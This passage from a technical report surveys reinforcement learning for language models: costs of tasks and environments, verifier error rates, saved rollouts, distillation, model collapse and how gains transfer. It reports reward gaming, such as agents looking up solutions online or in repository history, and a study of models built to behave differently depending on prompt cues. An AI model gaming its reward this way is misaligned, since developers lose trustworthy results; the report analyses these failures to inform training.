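The repair added only about a point after three rounds, but it allowed improvement to continue for two more rounds. Five rounds is a short run, and the answer key is still set by majority vote.

Near-copies also appear when a stronger model writes the questions. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o one example that asked for the degree of a polynomial, and all three of the new questions they print ask for the same thing. Having GPT-4o first describe the general type of problem produced more variety, but also a question about an elliptic curve that can't exist, one whose coefficient a_p is 1 for every prime p. A majority vote can't catch this, because a model can apply the standard formula in several attempts and get the same answer each time, even though the question is meaningless.

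Li, Jin and colleagues judge environments by correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world, and find that researchers have good methods only for correctness.

### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites.

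*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reported that by July 2026 leading developers were paying over $5,000 for a decent coding task. The startup Mechanize expected engineers earning more than $400,000 a year to make one good task a week, which comes to at least $7,700 in salary per task. Meta had assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许, July 2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, reported that the labs' data budgets would exceed $10 billion in 2026 and that the best software tasks cost over $10,000 each.

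At $5,000 each, 30,000 tasks like AutoBuilder's would cost $150 million, which explains the appeal of automation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that generated tasks tend to be less varied and less informative. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that developers spend about $2,400 in compute on each task, so a bad $200 task could waste twelve times its price in compute. Mechanize sells expensive tasks and has an interest in this conclusion, but the rise in coding prices is consistent with it.

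### Checks that accept wrong work

Even a small error rate in the verifier can spoil much of the data. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability α and rejects a correct one with probability β. The share of accepted attempts that are really correct is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

With β = 0, this gives:

| Model's true success rate | α = 1% | α = 5% |
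|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 29% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

Even if a verifier works well on moderately difficult tasks, most of the answers it rewards can be wrong on tasks the model can barely solve, which is where developers most want new data.

Measured error rates are scarce, but one audit suggests they can be high. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, and found real faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) adds that many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. The 虎嗅网 article doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, so the rate may not apply to the whole benchmark. The rate also measures how many tasks are faulty, so it can't be used as α or β in the formula.

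AutoBuilder's checks would miss many such faults. They show that the tests accept one repair, but not that the tests accept other correct repairs or reject bad ones. The request must also not reveal how the original programmer solved the problem, but if a test requires a particular function name, an agent that chooses another name will fail.

Filtering by pass rate removes some tasks with broken checks but keeps others. If a test rejects every correct solution, the model never passes and the filter removes the task. If a test accepts a shortcut that the model finds 5% of the time, the task looks ideally difficult. So does a question with a wrong answer key that the model sometimes matches by mistake. Guo and colleagues' method specifically favours questions with low but positive pass rates.

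### Reward gaming and process checks

Training makes these errors worse, because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. A shortcut that first appears in one attempt in a thousand can become the model's usual method. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this reward gaming as their main concern about quality, even though models had become less prone to it. In a coding task, for example, the agent may search online for the solution or find the later fix in the repository's history. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

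One remedy is to check the agent's steps as well as its result. SENTINEL subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the agent changes an order before confirming the customer's identity, and smaller amounts for malformed tool calls, repeated identical calls and excessive length. But designers can only penalise behaviour they have thought of, and a strict check may penalise a legitimate method they overlooked.

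A penalty for skipping the identity check can also have no effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group of attempts. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and score 0, and the eighth succeeds without the check and scores 0.5. The eighth attempt has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. Making the check a condition of success would avoid this.

### Work with no cheap check

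A program can test whether a customer's order has changed, but not whether a legal memo is persuasive. Kan and colleagues report that most verifiers are now rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a person or a language model uses to grade the work. A model can draft the rubric from recordings of many people doing similar jobs, and an expert then reviews it and sets the weights. Chinese developers pay about 10,000 yuan for a recording of a complete piece of work, according to 虎嗅网.

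A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and an agent can satisfy every item while doing poor work overall. A language model applying the rubric can also make mistakes. For its software tasks, the KAT team used the same closed model to produce example solutions and to judge them, so errors the model tends to make could go unnoticed. For web design, the team had professional designers score the pages, because a page can load without errors and still look terrible, but designers are too slow to grade millions of rollouts.

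The need for a clear rubric can also distort the tasks. Kan and colleagues complain that experts often produce contrived problems that are hard but unlike real work. In one task from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the model must write a travel itinerary from a prompt of over 1,000 words. In an office, much of the difficulty would be gathering the details in that prompt from emails and messages.

Without a reliable check, developers also lose their means of choosing tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that pass rates can calibrate difficulty in mathematics or programming, but that difficulty is poorly defined in open-ended work. A model that sets its own open-ended tasks may alternate between trivial and impossible ones, and tends to drift toward familiar, tidy problems and away from subjects such as subtle metaphor. R-Zero's agreement score can't replace pass rates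 here, because eight good essays on the same question will all be different. The largest matching group therefore contains one essay, and s is 1/8 however easy the question was.

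## Feeding the generated data into later training

People use "RL data" to mean three different things. The first is the rollouts a model trains on during reinforcement learning, once or a few times each, which the developer usually then discards. The second is successful rollouts that a developer saves and later uses as ordinary training text for the same model, its successor or a smaller one. The third is reasoning or tool-use records that a developer has a model write to prepare itself or another model for reinforcement learning that hasn't started yet. These records can look just like saved rollouts, but reinforcement learning didn't produce them, so their success as training data is only weak evidence that recycling rollouts works.

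Unlike the policy gradient, ordinary pretraining computes a loss on every token in a saved rollout. A model pretrained on the rollout therefore also learns to predict what the tools return and to imitate any false starts.

### Rollouts saved for later stages

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1. After one round of reinforcement learning, the team sampled many responses from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set before another round of reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop for Upstage's Korean and English model, which has 102 billion parameters. Upstage adds successful trajectories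 from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the supervised fine-tuning data.

Yandex's Alice AI team used such data at an earlier stage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an open 80-billion-parameter model whose training ended with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data, including trajectories from the team's own reinforcement learning runs. The team calls this the last stage of pretraining, but it fits this report's definition of mid-training.

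An early version trained on reasoning without tool use did much worse on most agent benchmarks than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same fine-tuning. Adding agent data closed much of the gap. The team also ran reinforcement learning on versions with and without agent data. They found that the version with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level, but they give no figures for this comparison.

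Even with figures, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the saved rollouts, because the agent data also included tool-use records converted from ordinary text, 7 billion tokens of trajectories from generated environments, and separate sets for search and software. The team found that about a billion tokens of search trajectories added roughly 3 points on BrowseCompPlus, a search benchmark, and that the software data added 7 points on an internal test and 3 on a fuller one. It doesn't describe either set as coming from its reinforcement learning runs, and it never tested the trajectories from those runs alone.

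The largest published gains are for the whole 280-billion-token stage. With the same fine-tuning afterwards, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the stage raised pass@32 from 24.3% to 96.9% without fine-tuning, but when the models with and without the stage were both fine-tuned, their pass@1 scores differed by only 3.8 points. The two gaps are hard to compare exactly because they use different measures, but the smaller gap after fine-tuning suggests that a short round of it can supply a good part of what the stage added.

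This practice complicates the dispute over sharpening and expansion. The released Alice model, which counts as a base model, solves 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts. Further reinforcement learning could hardly raise that figure, but some of the model's training data came from earlier reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a new model on an earlier model's rollouts, abilities the earlier model gained from reinforcement learning can become part of the new model's starting ability, and a pass@k comparison on the new model alone will miss them.

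### Traces written in advance

Much more of the generated text in mid-training seems to be preparatory. Besides converting tutorials, the LongCat team built small Python environments and mapped which tools depend on the output of others. A program picks a valid chain of tool calls, a model writes matching instructions for a simulated user, and the system runs the calls and checks the final state of the database. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* also describes adding alternative actions at each step of a trajectory and training the model to reason about which to take. Running the calls checks these records much as a verifier would, but the model being trained never attempted the tasks.

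Solar Open's mid-training relies heavily on such traces. Solar Pro 2 (an earlier Upstage model) and several open models wrote solutions to each difficult question, and the team combined two to five different approaches in a single document. The published figures for the size of this stage are inconsistent.

| Category | Tokens | Printed share | Share implied by the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 850 billion | 64% | 74% |
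| Long documents | 135 billion | 16% | 12% |
| Reused pretraining data | 170 billion | 20% | 15% |

The token counts add up to 1,155 billion, close to the printed total of 1,150 billion, but the printed shares fit a total of about 850 billion, with about 545 billion tokens of reasoning. The new traces made up about half of the reasoning category, so they came to between about 270 and 425 billion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek's 600,000 saved reasoning examples would total only 6 billion tokens even if they averaged 10,000 tokens each.

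Developers also have to decide how to record a trajectory. Most keep it as one long sequence. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open 7-billion-parameter model from China's Zhongguancun Academy, describes splitting interaction records into separate steps. Each step pairs a situation with the action taken in it and becomes a training example.

### Learning several methods first

In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's controlled experiment, splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and the reinforcement learning that followed beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (May 2026), RRV, Dineen and colleagues tested whether a model could write its own mid-training data. They took 64 problem-solving methods from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backward or splitting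 a problem into simpler parts. For each method and each GSM8K training question, they had Llama 3.2 3B write 128 solutions. They discarded the wrong ones and used a separate reward model to pick the solution that best followed the method.

They then fine-tuned Llama on up to 64 solutions per question and applied GRPO. The table shows pass@64 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. STaR, the comparison method, fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions without asking it for different methods.

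| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 methods per question | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 methods per question | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Without preparation, reinforcement learning lowered the model's pass@64 by about 2 points, the same kind of loss that Yue and colleagues had found. After preparation with 16 methods, it caused no loss. Of the prepared model's 3.9-point lead over reinforcement learning alone, 1.4 points came from a higher starting score and 2.5 from avoiding that loss. The result is therefore better evidence that preparation preserves a model's range than that it extends it.

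RRV and colleagues explain the effect through the size of a single update. Suppose the model gives one next token a probability of 1 − ε and spreads the rest thinly. If it samples that token, an update with learning rate η and advantage A changes the token's probability by about ηAε². If it instead divides its probability equally among N tokens, the change is about

ηA × (1/N)(1 − 1/N)

The multiplier on ηA is 0.0001 when ε = 0.01, and 0.19 when there are four equally likely options. The reward therefore barely changes a model that gives one continuation nearly all the probability, but it can shift probability between continuations if several are already likely. When an attempt fails, most of the probability it loses goes to the other likely options. The calculation assumes that each token's score can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a real network.

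Three controls help show which features of the training data mattered. Training on 463 questions with 16 methods each led to scores a relative 7% or so higher after reinforcement learning than training on 7,408 questions with one solution each, although both sets had 7,408 examples. Training on solutions that followed the methods but reached wrong answers made the model worse on all six benchmarks than reinforcement learning alone. Sixteen solutions per question from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, were less varied than Llama's own and led to a lower pass@64 after reinforcement learning.

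The model also combined methods more often after reinforcement learning. A judge model checked one solution to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and found more than one method in 17 solutions (57%), compared with 7 (23%) before reinforcement learning. The sample is small, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The data were not entirely self-generated, since the methods came from a human-written book and the reward model from elsewhere. Generating the data also took a lot of compute for the amount produced. Sampling 128 solutions for each of 16 methods on each of 7,473 questions takes about 15 million attempts, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek's run without demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning-only baseline did not get that extra compute.

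### Mixing fixed data with fresh attempts

The usual order of stages may itself cause some of the damage. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, an October 2026 study, start from the observation that one form of reinforcement learning is already next-token prediction on selected data. Let p(x) be the chance that the model solves problem x. With pass/fail scores,

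p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

∇ log p(x) = Σ_y [π(y | x) r(x, y) / p(x)] ∇ log π(y | x)

The term in square brackets is the probability of response y given that the response is correct. Raising log p(x) is therefore the same as fitting the model to its own correct responses. In practice the model makes N attempts, and each correct one gets a weight of 1 divided by the measured success rate. A problem solved once in 16 attempts then counts as much as one solved in all 16. Averaged over many samples, each problem's weight is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is pass@N.

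Pretraining text, demonstrations and correct rollouts can share one loss, so a developer can mix them in any proportion at any time. In principle, the correct rollouts can also come from an older version of the model, if they were saved, or from a different model, as in distillation. The update then imitates the successes of the model that produced them. The experiments mixed fresh rollouts only with a fixed corpus, though, so they don't test reusing old ones.

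The first experiment used a model with 124 million parameters and puzzles about which floor each person lives on. A program wrote about 510 million tokens of example solutions. The staged version finished pretraining, trained on these solutions, and then went through reinforcement learning. The mixed version trained on them during the last fifth of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning. The best mixed runs were more accurate than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before reinforcement learning, that staged run had been more accurate than every mixed run on the standard puzzles, so early accuracy was a poor guide to which model would end up more accurate.

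The staged model also lost most of its ability to predict English text. Its average loss on ordinary text rose from 2.5 to 12.4, which is worse than the 10.8 it would get by assigning every token the same probability. The mixed models stayed at 2.5. The staged model is a weak baseline, because developers normally include general text in mid-training to prevent such forgetting, as Upstage did with its 170 billion reused tokens.

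To separate the effect of mixing the data from that of using a single loss, Song and colleagues also trained on the same data but averaged the loss from each source separately. Neither version was consistently better, so the gains seem to come from when the model sees the data rather than from using one algorithm. Staged training also gave better accuracy at intermediate compute budgets.

The second experiment is closer to normal practice. It used reinforcement learning to train a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics, while a small share of the training tokens came from a general mid-training corpus. The staged model was trained on that corpus before reinforcement learning.

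| Share of general data | Mathematics | Coding | SciQ (science questions) | Change in loss on general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 50.2% | +0.074 |
| 0.5% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | −0.087 |
| 2% | 24.0% | 15.4% | 67.0% | −0.127 |
| 5% | 23.9% | 15.9% | 65.1% | −0.147 |
| Staged | 24.2% | 20.6% | 53.0% | +0.047 |

Mixing in general data protected general knowledge with almost no loss in mathematics, but single-attempt accuracy in coding fell by about a fifth or more. Stopping the general data halfway through recovered part of that loss. When all the models later went through reinforcement learning on coding, the mixed ones overtook the staged one in accuracy, and the model with 5% general data did best. None of the KL penalties that Song and colleagues tried gave the same combination of benefits.

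### Distillation from models trained by reinforcement learning

Saved rollouts can also train a different model. The DeepSeek team fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on its 800,000 examples. For comparison, it ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters.

| Qwen 32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
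|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

Copying worked far better for the smaller model, but the comparison leaves out the compute needed to train DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model it copied. The result shows that finding such solutions was harder for the smaller model than imitating them, but not that it could never have found them itself.

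Ordinary distillation has the weakness Lu described, that the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this in four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. Each token gets the score log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely.

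If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is +0.2. The student therefore learns which step went wrong. The negative of this score, averaged over text the student wrote, is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

Lu cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen3 team that started from a partly distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, again not counting the teacher's training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) adds that pass@64 stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning but rose to 93.3% after distillation.

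In Lu's test, the teacher was a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was the base model it came from. The student matched the teacher in roughly a seventh to a tenth as many steps as reinforcement learning had taken. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and once one model has found one, another can learn it with much less training. But the teacher's judgement replaces the verifier's, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

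### Model collapse and the case for filtering

The standard objection to training on generated data comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless text. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

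A bell curve illustrates the mechanism. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from the new curve, and so on. Each fit slightly underestimates the spread on average, so after t rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

The process cannot restore what a sample misses. With n = 100, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

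Reinforcement learning data differ because a verifier rejects some of the output. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. A successor that copies all its answers perfectly will also get 60%, but one that copies only the answers an accurate verifier accepts will see only correct examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested this idea in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) and found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline. RRV and colleagues' wrong-answer control also supports the idea, though it is an extreme case because unfiltered data would normally contain some correct answers.

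The reply holds only if the check is accurate enough for the task. The Alice team extracted mathematics problems and their answers from web pages, and found that rejecting solutions that disagreed with those answers made the model worse. Many of the extracted problems had lost a condition or been garbled, so correct solutions failed the check. The team got better results by keeping an answer when at least half of eight attempts agreed on it, although such a vote adds no outside evidence and can't catch an error that most attempts share.

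Checking the answer also leaves the rest of the text unfiltered. The Alice team saw this when it pretrained a model on answers written by a search system. Those answers usually gave a person's birth date along with their age. When an example in the prompt mentioned a birth year, the trained model gave birth years when asked for the ages of dead writers. Rewriting the training answers in varied styles removed the problem in the cases the team tested. Saved rollouts could pass on habits in the same way, such as an unnecessary tool call that happened to occur in successful attempts.

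Selection can also distort the mix of problems. If a developer saves every success, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, and an unsolved problem contributes none. This matters because the Alice team found that training on solutions to easier problems, even solutions from strong models, lowered scores on hard mathematics. Limiting the number of examples per problem, or using Song and colleagues' weighting, corrects the imbalance among solved problems but can't add examples of unsolved ones.

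Even a perfect verifier does not stop the loss of variety. Suppose a developer saves 16 correct solutions to each problem, and 5% of the model's correct solutions use an unusual method. The chance that none of the 16 uses it is 0.95^16, or 44%. If each new model reproduces the saved mix exactly, the chance that two correct solutions use different methods is multiplied by 1 − 1/16 per round, on average, which is the same form as for the bell curve. After ten rounds it averages 52% of its original value. In a real network, the unusual method might survive because the model also uses it on other problems.

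Developers can slow this loss of variety by choosing solutions that differ from one another, as RRV and colleagues did with Pólya's methods, or by continuing to train on older data. Both work best while the variety still exists. After several generations of saving only the most common successes, a developer may have to return to an earlier model or to human text to recover the lost methods.

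## How far the gains spread beyond the trained tasks

If reinforcement learning improves performance only on the tasks developers build and similar ones, every new kind of work will need its own environments. A modest collection of environments could help with many kinds of work if the gains also spread to less similar tasks.

### Two ways to widen the distribution

People who say that reinforcement learning widens a model's distribution may mean that training adds one kind of task at a time, so that practice with customer-service tools makes the model familiar with customer service but doesn't help it with legal research. Or they may mean that training teaches methods, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end, which the model then uses on tasks it has never practised.

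If training adds new regions to the training distribution, gains should be large on the trained tasks, smaller on similar ones and absent elsewhere. If it teaches methods, gains should appear wherever those methods help, even in other subjects, but should be small for a model that already uses them well.

A simple way to compare experiments is to calculate

transfer ratio = gain on untrained tasks / gain on trained tasks

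The spread of gains can be measured by dividing the gain on untrained tasks by the gain on trained ones. If training adds 20 points on trained tasks and 5 on untrained ones, the ratio is 0.25. A negative ratio means that training raised scores on the trained tasks but lowered them on the others. A high ratio doesn't prove that the model learned a method. Du and colleagues found that much of an early gain can come from answering in the required format, which would raise scores on any benchmark with the same format.

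### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, based on Margaret Boden's typology of creativity. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a trained type, compositional means combining two skills that the model practised separately, and transformative means replacing a familiar method with a different one. Programs generated the problems from about 40 templates. For each test, the team used GRPO to train a model, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems.

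In the exploratory test, the model trained on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and then attempted level 3. On logic puzzles it gained 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at level 3, a transfer ratio of 0.87. On geometry problems it gained 31 and 8 points, a ratio of 0.26. The benefit disappeared at higher levels. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level-3 greatest-common-divisor problems from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

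In one compositional test, the model trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, on finding the roots of a polynomial. It was then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 (the answer is x² + 1). Training did not improve performance on this combination. Most other combinations gained around 6 points or less, although accuracy on one of the separate skills had risen by nearly 70 points. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced those gains.

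Some individual skills were still weak after training, which makes the compositional result harder to interpret. Accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%. If a combined problem needs that skill and another that the model applies correctly 80% of the time, and the two fail independently, the model should solve only about 18% of such problems even if it combines the skills perfectly.

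In the transformative test, the model practised finding roots by trying out candidate fractions and factoring. It then had to solve

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

which has no rational root. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

The equation is quadratic in t⁵, with solutions t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4. Both give x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5) ≈ 0.196. On most problems of this kind, accuracy stayed close to zero after training. On one type of matrix problem, it fell from 70% to about 40%, while accuracy on the ordinary version rose by 56 points.

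Every training problem rewarded only the familiar method, so the worse performance on matrix problems is not surprising. The test shows that practice with one method doesn't produce a different one, but not what would happen if the training problems required the model to choose among many methods.

Other studies of composition have mixed results, probably because they test combinations of different things. *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition* uses Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and built expressions with shapes they had not practised. But every Countdown solution uses the same arithmetic, so the task is closer to the longer word problems in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's controlled study than to OMEGA's pairings.

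In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write small programs that combine several operations. The models learned to combine operations during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations. A handful of fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to teach the ability, while about ten times as much data that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

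Even a general method such as checking can do harm if the model applies it badly. Sun and colleagues found that in about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning.

### Transfer between subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer between much less similar tasks. They compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

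Results varied greatly between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. In other subjects, three lost more than 23 points, while the remaining 15 gained an average of 1.3. Scores outside programming changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points for the three sizes of Absolute Zero Reasoner, a coding model trained with almost no outside data. This variation makes it hard to generalize about reinforcement learning from the average.

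Some of the scores are also too low to measure reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got 3.26% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, and a version trained on finance got 1.28%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing would get about a third of the questions right. The models must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

Hu and colleagues also trained models themselves, which removes many of the differences between training recipes. The table shows the runs that used only mathematics problems.

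| Starting model and algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in other subjects | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 | −0.58 |
| The same model, DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 | −0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 | 0.22 |

The gap between trained and untrained subjects is about 5 points in every row. Hu and colleagues conclude from this that weak transfer is a property of reinforcement learning and doesn't depend on the starting model. But Llama did show a statistically significant improvement in the other subjects. One possible reason is that Llama had more to gain from learning general methods, because the Qwen model had already learned the patterns of a reasoning model during distillation and Llama had not. A single comparison between two quite different models can't establish this, but the possibility matters for the wider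 study because seven of the 18 open models also started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Training on either mathematics or programming improved performance in both. The open models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics, and those trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points in programming and 2.2 in mathematics. In knowledge-heavy fields, the scores of models trained on either or both fell by only 0.3 points on average. Hu and colleagues think this is because proofs and programs proceed by strict logical steps, while legal or medical questions need more interpretation. Those questions may also depend on facts that a model can't work out by checking its reasoning, such as a drug's side effects.

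In one of the controlled runs, a model trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved significantly in mathematics, which it had not been trained on, and got worse in the field it had been trained on. This result is difficult to explain if training only adds regions.

### Repairing the damage from imitation

How well reinforcement learning appears to generalise also depends on what it is compared with. A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In one of its tasks, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning did much better under the new rule than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

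Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced this result and tested the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only at the end. Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 out of 1,100 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the earlier peak.

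Reinforcement learning helped only if it began between fine-tuning checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of its training problems, so its attempts included a good mix of successes and failures.

Jin and colleagues attribute part of the repair to how the two methods treat problems with several correct answers. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, a demonstration might give (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the equally correct 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) less likely, because it doesn't match the demonstration. A verifier accepts both, so reinforcement learning doesn't penalise the model for finding a different correct solution.

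The finding weakens the slogan, since the model had already generalised better during fine-tuning. But the ordinary training and test losses didn't show when generalisation peaked. To stop at the peak, a developer would need a test with the changed rule, and in practice nobody knows in advance which rule will change. Reinforcement learning is still useful if it restores the lost generalisation without such a test.

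### Agents in environments they never practised in

For agents, the best evidence of broad gains comes from training in many different environments. The report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an agent built 1,827 such environments. Given a type of task such as trip planning, the agent collected relevant data in a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then wrote a simple task, a solution that could use only those tools, and a program to check the result. It made the task harder in stages, adding tools as needed.

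In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The limits on spending and restaurant ratings for the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. A valid plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. The team kept only the 4,417 tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned version of the model, using only these tasks. The model's scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on two other benchmarks, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, which test agents on tools connected through a common protocol. The training included none of the benchmarks' environments or tools. An earlier model, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and coding, did not improve on these benchmarks.

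Both results suggest that some gains spread, but not very far. Search and coding also give a model plenty of practice in checking its work and recovering from mistakes, so if those methods carried over to every task, the earlier model should have improved too. The synthetic environments resemble the benchmarks more closely, since both involve calling unfamiliar functions and satisfying a customer's or user's conditions. The model may have learned to use new tools in general, a very useful but limited skill. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

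Reinforcement learning may not be essential for this kind of transfer. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 6,800 synthetic environments with 73,883 tools. Qwen3 models trained on example trajectories from these environments improved on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real services. *DIVE* (2026) also aims for variety, but its system runs real tools first and then writes tasks that the recorded results can answer. It uses these tasks for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

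Training in a single environment helps much less. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for agents that were each trained in one environment and tested in others with different actions and background knowledge. Scores in the unseen environments rose by an average of 3.32 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 3.44 points for models with 7 billion. Scores rose for most combinations of training and test environments but fell for some. Agents trained in WebShop, ALFWorld or a search task improved on average in the other environments.

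*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two features of the training environment that help training carry over: how much information the agent receives about the state of the world and how much planning the task requires. A developer who wants broad gains might therefore do better with a few demanding environments than with many simple ones, although the DeepSeek result suggests that variety also helps.

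### When training switches a behaviour on and off

A model can also fail to transfer a skill because it behaves differently when a task looks unlike its training. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes models that researchers gave this fault in order to study it. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to follow different policies depending on cues in the prompt. In one experiment, two training sets contained identical questions with different formatting tags, and reinforcement learning on either set reduced performance on the other to zero.

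A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the model follows one policy with probability w and another with probability 1 − w. The first policy answers questions correctly under tag A and fails under tag B, and the second does the opposite. Then

success under tag A = w

success under tag B = 1 − w

Training on tag A pushes w toward 1, so success under tag B falls toward 0, even though the questions are the same. A third policy that worked under both tags would score no higher on tag A than the first policy, so training on A alone gives it no advantage, but training on both tags would.

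The paper acknowledges that its setup is deliberately simple and may not resemble natural failures. But ordinary training contains similar cues. A coding environment usually has a tidy request and a set of tests, and a model could learn to work carefully only when they are present. Gu and colleagues' agents relied on the original names of their actions, a comparable weakness that nobody had designed.

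### Turning new tasks into familiar ones

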